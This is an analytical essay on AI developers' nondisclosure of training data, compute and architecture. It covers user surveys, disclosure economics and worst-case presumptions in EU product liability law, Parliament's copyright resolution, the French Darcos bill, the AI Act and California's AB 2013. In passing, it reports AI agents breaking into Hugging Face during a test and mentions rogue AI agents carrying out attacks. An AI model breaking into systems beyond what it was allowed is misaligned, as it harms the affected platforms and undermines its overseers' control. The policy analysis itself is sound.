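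Many users don't know when a developer has left information undisclosed. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who built AI systems or products, and 56 who worked on policy. Of these 400 people, 112 couldn't say whether an AI tool they used came with information about its training data. Only 32% of ordinary users had heard of model cards, the standard documents in which developers describe their models, compared with 76% of builders. The sample came from an online panel and the researchers' own contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for users in general, but the gap between users and builders is wide enough that it probably does.

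**Customers may not care about internals.** In that case developers lose nothing by keeping quiet, however sceptical their customers are. On a scale from 1 to 5, all three groups in the survey gave every one of 13 kinds of transparency an average of about 4 or more, but people can rate everything as important when they don't have to choose. When Smith and colleagues made people choose, ordinary users cared most about whether the output was accurate and what happened to their personal data. For an everyday question to a chatbot, every group's top choices were the sources of the answer, an explanation of it and a measure of the system's confidence. None of these would require a developer to disclose anything about its training.

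Professional buyers are more interested. The share of builders who picked at least one item from a list that included training data, benchmarks and independent audits was 56% when they had to judge an answer and 77% when they had to choose between models. The Index fits this too, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that sell to both businesses and consumers, and about five times as high on how they made the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it wants to know more about it. But there are only four such companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39.

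Buyers who want to know how a model was built don't always find out. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the bank Citigroup complaining that most developers don't disclose their training data, which "forces users of generative AI to blindly trust their claims". Unraveling requires customers to notice and distrust silence, as Citigroup does, but their distrust must also hurt the developer. It may not if the other leading developers are just as silent or if the bank cares more about performance.

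*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines 39 factsheets that vendors filled in for government buyers. The vendors generally gave relevant answers but often left out basic technical details. The factsheets scored worst on training data and evaluation, where 22 of the 39 earned one point out of three. The vendors apparently expected agencies to read vague answers more charitably than buyers do in Milgrom's model.

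**Firms may withhold information because disclosing it would help competitors.** Developers themselves give this explanation. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 items with the same sentence, which said the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that compute figures, combined with parameter counts and a description of the architecture and data, could show competitors how it builds its models. A company hiding something embarrassing would say the same, so these statements are weak evidence on their own.

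The timing is better evidence. Customers probably didn't become more trusting between 2024 and 2025, so their naivety doesn't easily explain why companies stopped answering questions they had once answered. Developers may well have had more to lose by disclosing. Wan and colleagues point to the copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to say less about data, and to the enormous investments in computing, which developers may see as their main advantage over rivals. They also note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. This pattern would fit developers protecting valuable secrets, but it would also fit unraveling if they regard a high compute figure as bad news, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the scores.

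IBM doesn't fit this explanation well. It earned all 34 points for disclosing how it made its model, and published an estimated cost of $10 million for a version of Granite 3 with 8 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences between companies that transparency depends heavily on what each company chooses. IBM's case shows that a commercial developer can answer every question and stay in business. But rivals probably have less to gain from copying a $10 million model than from copying the leading ones, so IBM's openness is weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Google would lose by giving the same answers.

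Indifference and cost seem to explain more of the leading developers' nondisclosure than naivety does. Naivety matters most among ordinary users, who might not act on the information even if they thought harder about its absence.

### Which of these a default would cure

The running example shows how much depends on the reason for the silence. Suppose that disclosure either is free or costs each developer 40.

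| What follows from silence | Who discloses if it is free | Who discloses if it costs 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The audience treats every developer alike | Nobody has a reason to | Nobody |
| The audience always assumes a score of 50 | Scores below 50 | Scores below 10 |
| The audience is fully sceptical | Everyone except the very worst | Scores below 20 |
| The law presumes a score of 100 | Everyone except the very worst | Scores up to 60 |

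The 20 in the third row is the score at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If every developer above 20 is silent, their average score is 60, so a sceptical audience assumes 60. A developer at exactly 20 would also bear 60 by disclosing (its own 20 plus the cost of 40). Developers therefore do better to disclose below 20 and to stay silent above it.

A worst-case default solves the problem of naivety because it does not need a sceptical audience. The experiment gives some reason to expect developers to respond to it. Senders had a good idea of what receivers would assume and mostly acted on it, so a fixed, published penalty should be at least as easy to act on. The developer with a score of 75, which saved 6 by staying silent with the laboratory audience, would instead save 25 by disclosing.

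Customers' indifference is harder to fix. A worst-case default can penalise silence where the market doesn't, but only about the facts that the law names, and it won't make customers read what developers disclose. It could do more for people who aren't customers, such as an author whose books a developer used without permission. Even perfectly sceptical customers would have no particular reason to punish silence about those books, so educating consumers wouldn't bring the information out.

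In the last column of the table, a worst-case default raises the share of developers that disclose from 20%, with a fully sceptical audience, to 60%, but each of them still pays the disclosure cost of 40.

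## Which AI laws and bills presume the worst about undisclosed information?

From 9 December 2026, courts across the European Union are due to presume the worst when a company withholds evidence about a harmful product, including AI software. The rule comes from product liability law, and only people who have already suffered harm can use it. Most other presumptions about AI are still proposals, and some that look like worst-case defaults are triggered by something other than a failure to disclose. The four parts of the invented compute rule (trigger, presumption, consequence and rebuttal) help tell them apart.

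### Withheld evidence in product liability cases

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for the harm that defective products cause, even if they took every care. It covers software, including cloud software, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

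Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and he ends up in hospital. To win damages, he has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that he was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. He has the conversation and his medical records, but he doesn't know how the developer trained the model to answer medical questions or whether the developer had found the same mistake in testing.

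Under Article 9, he can ask the court for that evidence once he has shown enough to make his claim plausible. The developer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If it doesn't, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the chatbot was defective. The court must also presume that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut both presumptions, though it will often need the evidence it withheld to do so.

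This is deliberately close to a worst-case default. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe the presumption as "an incentive to comply" with the duty to disclose. A developer can't avoid the duty by saying that no existing document covers the question, because a court can make it create one by compiling the evidence it has. The duty is harder to apply to a developer that never recorded the fact, since it covers only evidence at the developer's disposal.

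The pressure to disclose depends on the size of the claim. Suppose a man claims €100,000 and nobody disputes his injury or its cause. A developer that stays silent loses the €100,000. One that discloses spends perhaps €20,000 on compiling the evidence, and loses the €100,000 only if the court finds a defect. Disclosure is therefore the better choice if the developer puts its chance of losing below 80%. But if it expects disclosure to cost it another €1 million because the details might reach a rival, it will stay silent and pay the man. Fifty such claims could change that decision, because silence would then cost €5 million, while the expected loss from a rival learning the details would still be €1 million.

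Judges can reduce the risk of a leak by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing, or by allowing access only to redacted versions. These limits make disclosure less damaging for the developer, but they may also keep the evidence from anyone outside the courtroom.

Another part of Article 10 weakens the incentive to disclose. Even after a developer has disclosed its evidence, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them. One of the legislators' examples of such a difficulty is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A developer that discloses is still better off than one that stays silent, because the claimant has to show that the defect is likely, but its advantage is smaller than in the running example.

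The directive could make developers disclose some details of how their models are built. Its preamble mentions claimants' lack of information on "how a product was produced and how it operates", which would include training methods if they bore on the injury. The man in hospital might learn how the developer trained the model on medical questions, but he'd have no reason to ask for its parameter count. Writers can't use the directive to find out whether a developer trained on their books, because it covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss.

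### How far the directive has got

The published text applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed this to "after 8 December", so a product that goes on sale on the 9th is covered. Older products stay under the previous law, from 1985, but AI models may not stay under it for long, because a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release.

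A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law, and many are late. According to *EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Reed Smith (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Another twelve member states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

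The delay matters to claimants because an injured person generally can't invoke a directive directly against a private company, although national courts have to interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can. For some months, a claimant may therefore benefit from a presumption in Germany but not in Spain.

National laws will differ somewhat even after every country has implemented the directive. Reed Smith notes that some countries are writing new disclosure rules while others rely on existing court procedure. It also notes that Belgium's government accepts that the directive goes further than the document requests Belgian courts now allow. Finland and Sweden have drafted a looser test for "excessive difficulties", which might make it easier for claimants to get the presumption that applies after disclosure. It is unclear whether the directive permits this, since it generally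 forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a companion to the Product Liability Directive that would have applied a similar presumption to negligence claims. If a company disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the company could show otherwise. Businesses as well as individuals could have sued, and over kinds of harm that product liability law leaves out.

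The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament that October. Alex Agius Saliba, a leading Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a liability act covering AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was already a full rulebook. Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the package that reduced the Act's requirements. That package took effect on 27 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

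The product liability directive may not cover a model that does damage during an internal test, because it applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. It also compensates only individuals, so if an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would have to rely on other law. But the October debate was mostly about who should pay for harm, and a new act could settle that without any presumption about withheld evidence. Such an act would do little to increase disclosure.

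### Parliament's presumption that a developer used protected works

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament asked for something much closer to a worst-case default for training data. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls on the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption covering every generative AI model or system on the EU market. If a provider had not fully met its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used protected works, either in training or in producing answers. Parliament adopted the resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, but it has no legal force.

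These transparency duties go well beyond current law. Members wanted an itemised list of all copyrighted content used for training, wherever the training took place. They suggested that providers send the information to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office, which could notify the rights holders. A provider that lost in court because of the presumption would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs.

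A pending case shows the difficulty rights holders face without such a rule. Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In a November 2026 opinion advising that court before it rules, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on these articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical and inadmissible. Under Parliament's presumption, Like Company would not have needed that support, because the court would have assumed that Google had trained on the articles unless Google had supplied a full list of its training data.

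However, the trigger is flawed because it treats all incomplete disclosures alike. If a developer listed 99% of the protected works it had used, it would still not have complied fully, and a court could presume that it had used any relevant work, just as if it had listed none. A developer that cannot produce a complete list is therefore not rewarded for producing a nearly complete one. Parliament left room to fix this by writing in the preamble that the presumption should apply "under certain conditions", which a bill would have to spell out.

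How much a developer would gain by answering also depends on how much protected work it has used. If the risk score in the running example is the share of protected works that a developer has used, a developer with a score of 10, which trained mostly on licensed material, has a strong reason to prove it. A developer with a score of 95 has almost no reason to answer, because the presumption is nearly always true of it. Parliament refers to evidence of "widespread violation of copyright rules" by AI providers. If that is right, the presumption would help authors win cases against the largest developers but would do little to make those developers publish lists, which would come instead from the few companies that had been careful.

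An earlier version of the text called for an irrebuttable presumption. Communia (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, welcomed the change to a rebuttable one as "more proportionate and legally sound". The change is fairer, because a developer that had never used a book could otherwise lose a case about it, but it also reduces the pressure to disclose. Under an irrebuttable presumption, a developer would have to publish its list in advance, since it couldn't repair the omission later. Under a rebuttable one, it can publish nothing, wait to be sued, and then try to answer about that one work, although proving that a work is absent from the data raises other problems.

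How much the presumption would harm a developer that stays silent depends on whether training on protected works is legal. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out. If the exception covers AI training, a developer loses nothing when a court presumes that it used a book whose author never opted out. Szpunar saw no conflict between this use and the normal exploitation of the works, a view that favours developers, but the Court of Justice is free to disagree.

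The European Commission has not committed itself, though it welcomed the resolution in general terms in its formal reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). On 29 September it opened a consultation on copyright, with answers due by 3 November (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*). Its questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. The Commission calls the initiative "potential", which suggests that a law is some way off.

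### The Darcos bill in France

The French Senate has gone further than the EU by passing a bill, sponsored by Senator Laure Darcos. The Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would add one short article to the Intellectual Property Code. In any civil dispute, courts would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work, unless there is proof to the contrary ("sauf preuve contraire"). The presumption would apply as soon as a clue (*indice*) from the system's development, deployment or output makes that use plausible ("rend vraisemblable cette utilisation"). The rule would also apply to cases already before the courts when the law took effect.

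The Senate passed the bill on 8 April 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). The Socialist group then put the bill on the National Assembly's agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for its own proposals, but the deputies ran out of time before they reached it. They have not voted on it.

The Darcos bill and Parliament's resolution would both have courts presume that a developer used a work. The resolution would apply the presumption when the developer fails to disclose. The Darcos bill would apply it when there is a sign that the work was used, even if the developer has published everything. A company that has published nothing could avoid the bill's presumption if no such sign is found.

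This could even discourage disclosure. Imagine two developers that both trained on a newspaper's archive. One publishes a list of its sources that includes the newspaper's website, and the other publishes nothing. A journalist who wants to sue the first developer can cite the list as a clue about its "development". To sue the second, the journalist has to get the model to produce something resembling an article, or find some other trace. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to say as little as possible about their data.

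Once a case has begun, the bill encourages disclosure, because the developer has to show that it didn't use the work, and its training records are the obvious place to look. So the bill might increase disclosure to courts, one work at a time, while reducing disclosure to the public. Even in court, the answer could be narrow, because the bill refers to "use" without specifying training, and a chatbot can also use an article by looking it up on the web. In the Like Company case, Szpunar accepted that Gemini had presumably looked up the articles on the web, but found no support for the claim that it had been trained on them. A French court with the same facts would have its clue, but it would still have to decide which kind of use the clue made plausible.

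The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on how weak a clue judges would accept. If it were enough that a book was online and that the developer had trained on much of the web, almost every author would qualify. The bill would then work much like the resolution, except that even a fully transparent developer would have to defend itself.

### What the EU AI Act does instead

The EU AI Act also contains a presumption that people sometimes mistake for a worst-case default. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That puts it in the class of models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that could spread across the EU's economy or society. Its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion.

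The trigger here is a known figure. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties don't apply. Those arguments would presumably be about what the model can do, so a provider could make them without revealing anything about its architecture or data.

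If EngGPT2's developer had stayed silent, the invented rule would have put even this small model in the strictest class, while the AI Act would have created no presumption. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, using evidence such as the model's size, test results and number of users, but it must then justify the classification. A worst-case default would shift that burden to the developer.

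The Act relies on plain duties and fines to deal with undisclosed information. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation covering nearly all of a model's internals and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, when it asks. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. A provider that ignores a formal request, or answers it with incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

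The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first requests for information about three weeks later, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The recipients reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the questions concerned their safety practices and compliance with the Act.

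On paper, this is the strongest requirement in any of these laws to disclose information about a model's internals, and it involves no presumption. As is usual with a plain duty, officials must notice and prove a failure before they can impose a fine. They must also keep what they learn confidential, so authors and researchers see little of it. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

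The EU could fairly easily add a worst-case default to this system. If a provider didn't answer a request about its compute within, say, 30 days, the AI Office could presume that the model was above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would help with mid-sized developers that didn't want to answer, but it would add nothing for the companies that train the largest models, because those models are above the threshold and the companies already have the duties that the presumption would bring.

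### Liability and approval in the United States

American legislators have concentrated on liability and on approval before release. Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that several senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents. Such liability makes harm more expensive for a developer, but it doesn't by itself remove the injured person's burden of proof. A developer that expects its records to look bad in court may even disclose less.

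American courts already have a general power that resembles the European presumption in Article 10. If a party disobeys an order to hand over evidence, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to treat the facts in question as established. Judges may choose milder sanctions, and the rule has no special provisions for AI. This power may be one reason why there has been less demand for a new presumption in the United States.

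Some members of Congress want to require approval before the most advanced models are released, which would shift the burden of proof much further. A developer could not release its model until it satisfied an agency that the model was safe enough, even if nobody had a specific reason to suspect a danger. Such a law would in effect treat every unapproved model as too dangerous to release.

In terms of the running example, the burden on a silent developer is then the loss of all its sales, which for a leading company is far more than it would lose by almost any disclosure. The agency also decides what evidence counts, so it could ask for training data or methods if it thought they mattered. But an agency concerned with cyberattacks might be satisfied with test results, and the developer would then get approval without revealing how it built the model. Approval before release also does not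 cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Ranking the rules

The table ranks the rules by how closely they match a worst-case default, regardless of their legal force. Parliament's resolution comes first because a developer would face the presumption for failing to disclose, before anybody had asked a court for evidence. The product liability directive comes second because its presumption requires an injury, a lawsuit and a request for evidence. The table omits plain duties with fines, such as the AI Act's documentation rules or California's AB 2013 on training data, because they contain no presumption.

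| Rule | Trigger | Presumption | Consequence | Rebuttal | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. European Parliament's resolution | The provider has not fully met its transparency duties | It used the protected work | Liability for any infringement, plus legal costs | Proof that it did not use the work | A request without legal force |
| 2. Product Liability Directive | The defendant fails to disclose evidence after a plausible claim | The product was defective | Damages, if the defect caused the harm | Evidence that there was no defect | Covers products released from 9 December 2026, but many countries are late |
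| 3. AI Liability Directive | The defendant disobeys a court order about evidence | It breached its duty of care | Damages, if the breach caused the harm | Evidence that it met the duty | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| 4. Approval before release | The developer has no approval | In effect, the model is too dangerous | No release | Whatever evidence the agency requires | Under discussion in the US Congress |
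| 5. Darcos bill | A clue makes use of the work plausible | The provider used it | Liability for any infringement | Proof that it did not use the work | Passed by the French Senate, awaiting a vote in the Assembly |
| 6. EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | The model has high-impact capabilities | Extra safety duties | Arguments that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |

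## Would developers answer with internals or with something less revealing?

If the law accepts several kinds of evidence for lifting a worst-case default, a developer will offer the least burdensome kind that works. That evidence may have nothing to do with how the developer built the model.

If a model were presumed dangerous, its developer could respond with test results. If the developer were presumed to have copied a novel, it could produce a list of licences that includes the publisher's, which would end the dispute without disproving the use. If the model were presumed to have used a lot of compute, the developer would only need to disclose the amount.

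Training compute reveals very little else about how a model is built. Willison (2026) describes Inkling, a model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, trained on 45 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Inkling's training took roughly 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion operations, or 1.1 × 10²⁵. Nobody could work out Inkling's internals from that total, because a model with half the active parameters and twice the data would give the same one.

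### One presumption and three ways to lift it

Suppose the law presumes a risk score of 100, and a developer has three ways to prove that its true score is 30. The costs below are invented. Disclosing the full file costs the most because rivals might obtain it.

| Evidence | Cost | Total burden for a score of 30 | Who would answer if only this evidence counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results of safety tests | 5 | 35 | Scores up to 95 |
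| An auditor's certificate on how the developer filtered its data | 15 | 45 | Scores up to 85 |
| A full file on architecture, data and methods | 50 | 80 | Scores up to 50 |

If the presumption holds "unless the developer shows that the model is safe", developers can respond with test results, an auditor's certificate or the full file, and every developer that answers will send test results. If it holds "unless an independent auditor confirms how the developer filtered its training data", they will send the certificate. They will reveal the internals only if the law requires the full file.

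The drawback of the strict wording, under which only the file counts, is that developers with scores above 50 do better to stay silent and bear the burden of 100. The regulator then learns a lot about the safer half of the industry but nothing specific about the more dangerous half. Under the loose wording, nearly all developers answer, but they reveal only test results.

A regulator could also encourage developers to disclose internals, without requiring it, by adding the same safety margin to any score based on tests or a certificate instead of the full file. Tests would still be less burdensome than a certificate, and the full file is 45 points more burdensome than tests, so the developer with a score of 30 would switch to the file once the margin exceeded 45. A margin that large on a 100-point scale would be hard to defend in court unless the regulator had good reason to distrust the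 tests and certificates.

### When there is no worst answer

Even the strictest rule has to specify what to presume about a developer that stays silent. Unraveling also depends on a shared presumption, because outsiders can read silence as bad news only if they agree on which news is bad. *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez, 2014) shows when full disclosure can last because everyone attributes any unexpected statement to one particular type of speaker. With risk scores, that type is the developer with a score of 100, but there is no obvious equivalent for a question about architecture.

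*Disclosing Multiple Product Attributes* (Sun, 2011) models a seller whose product has a quality that all buyers want more of and another feature that is a matter of taste, such as the strength of a coffee. Full disclosure is still possible in this model, but it is no longer the only outcome. In the others, the seller reveals the strength only when it is close to the middle. If the seller says nothing, buyers know that the coffee is either very mild or very strong but not which, so those who like it mild and those who like it strong may both risk buying it. Sellers known for high quality are even less likely to disclose the strength.

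A product can also have several qualities that people weigh differently. In *Score Disclosure*, Celik and Drugov (2022) found a stable outcome in which a seller reveals the average of two qualities and nothing about either one. Every buyer prefers a higher average, so unraveling forces the seller to reveal it, but the seller can still hide the mix of qualities behind it. Full disclosure is stable too, but the seller earns less from it. Their model concerns a monopolist setting a price, but the result probably carries over to a regulator that bases the burden on an overall score. A developer rated 20 for its data and 60 for its training methods could report the same 40 as one rated 40 for both.

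Some field evidence supports this. American health plans could take part in one survey that gave them an overall status and in another that measured them service by service. Sun notes that participation was consistently higher in the first.

So how well can a drafter define the worst case for each of the internals?

**Compute** is the easiest to rank, as the invented three-class rule showed. The ranking is clear and everyone can apply it, but it is only a rough guide to danger, because two models with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

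The worst case for data provenance depends on the complaint. For a novelist, it is that the developer trained on the novel without permission. For someone worried about biological weapons, it is that the data included detailed work on dangerous viruses. A developer that used only licensed material would satisfy the novelist, but its model might still have learned from licensed virology journals. A drafter therefore has to presume specific facts one at a time, and the developer can rebut each one without describing the rest of the dataset.

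**Training methods** are harder to set a worst case for, because researchers disagree about which ones are risky. The best candidates are practices that would undermine other evidence. For example, a good result on a safety test means little if the developer trained its model on the test questions. A law could presume that developers did this unless they show how they kept the questions out.

**Architecture** is the hardest to set a worst-case default for, because there is no accepted ordering of designs from safe to dangerous. Inkling is a *mixture of experts*, which means that only some parts of the network work on any given token. Nobody can say whether that makes it more or less dangerous than an equally capable model that uses every parameter for every token. A drafter might presume that a model reasons in a form people can't read, since that would worry many safety researchers. But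 the developer could rebut this by showing that the model reasons in text, while keeping the rest of the design secret.

Developers may want to hide their training data more than their architecture. Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's general design and size, and anyone who downloads the model can study the design in detail. But Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's documentation of its training data.

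### What California's plain duty brought out

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, shows how developers respond to a plain disclosure duty that specifies which points they must address but not how much detail to give. *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites that includes a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve points. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* addresses these points in a few paragraphs for all of the company's systems together.

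| What the summary has to cover | OpenAI's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, synthetic data |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help its systems "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers | "trillions of tokens" |
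| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Whether any have copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some "may be protected by copyright" and some are in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed them | It partners with third parties to access some data |
| Whether they include personal information | Some "may" |
| Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some "may" |
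| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "a variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Dates of first use | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

Anthropic's document is longer. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, found several of Anthropic's answers weak. Anthropic put its training data at "billions of tokens", which Johnston estimates is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. (Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024.) The phrase is technically true, since a trillion is a thousand billion, but it would mislead most readers. The document doesn't say when the datasets were first used, and it mentions neither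 the company's project to buy and scan books nor the pirated books that came to light in court. Johnston still thinks it may be the best of the leading companies' disclosures.

Google published a brief statement covering products from Search to Gemini. xAI also posted a summary, while suing to overturn the law.

How much an outsider learned depended on what each company had already disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that Anthropic's general account of its web crawler was already public, so that part of the new document added little. xAI had said nothing about how it acquired its data, according to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, and its summary now at least names broad groups of sources. An illustrator still can't find out whether a model trained on a particular drawing. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training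 data?* (2026), the summary at best offers a source and a collection period to check.

The vagueness arose during drafting. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of the bill would have required developers to give the format of their data points and sample values. After companies objected, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges. A developer can comply with wording like this and keep its valuable knowledge secret. The legal institute LawAI gives the example of a company with a secret method for filtering data, which could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

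A worst-case default would have changed little here unless legislators had also asked for more information. If California had presumed the worst possible answer to any of the twelve points a developer skipped, the presumption would probably never have applied to OpenAI, whose page touches on all twelve. Milgrom's sceptical reader would take "may be protected by copyright" to mean "is", but OpenAI loses nothing by that reading because the law imposes no burden on developers that answer yes.

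### The same company under the European template

Training summaries under the EU's AI Act follow a set template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a single model in seven pages. It lists Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source of text, and three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data. It dates the web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. The company's Californian summary includes none of these details.

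However, OpenAI's answers become vague again where the template allows it. OpenAI listed kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources", in the field for the most relevant domain names it had crawled. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has a very similar list in the same field, and neither company named a domain there. The template has no field for architecture or training compute, and OpenAI volunteered neither.

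The template's size bands are too wide to distinguish one model from another. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band for text, which starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit. That band includes both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. Yes-or-no questions about sources distinguished the models better. Meta, OpenAI and xAI had used all six kinds of source, while the Swiss model Apertus had used only public datasets.

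The threat of fines seems to have made developers publish summaries of their training data. The duty to publish them began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found only five. In March, the same researchers reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. By late July, days before fines became possible, all three had published summaries, but without naming their domains. The work of writing a summary can't have been the obstacle, because the small team behind Apertus had earned top marks for its own months earlier.

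### Three fallacies of data transparency

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three mistakes behind laws of this kind. A worst-case default could help with two of them.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. An author who wants to protect a book needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data. They found no current policy that requires it. AB 2013 instead requires developers to state whether their data include any copyrighted material, and the data for almost every large model do. A default can't close this gap, because lawmakers who ask for the wrong information in a disclosure duty can make the same mistake when they write the default.

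The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what they actually disclose. Shen and colleagues compare AI summaries with American food labels, which inspired many of the proposals. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies later stopped checking labels this way. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A full answer could help a copyright owner win far more than that, so a developer may rationally prefer to break the transparency law. A default could make a real difference here because it would penalize silence without anyone having to bring a case about the missing summary, though it would not make the answers true.

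The *impact gap* lies between disclosure and any change in how developers behave. Customers may not understand a summary, or may have no better model to switch to. Companies can also over-report. After an American law made food companies declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, since declaring too much carries little risk. AI developers can over-report in a similar way by writing "may" in their summaries. A default doesn't depend on customers in this way. It could also discourage over-reporting, provided that it treats "may include" as "includes" and that this answer puts the developer at a disadvantage.

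### Is testing enough?

A regulator worried about danger might be content if developers chose to send test results instead of internals. Tests measure what the model does, which is closer to what the regulator cares about than a list of data sources.

But testing from outside can miss problems. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. If the public has ten million conversations a day with the model, the model will give dangerous help about 100 times a day.

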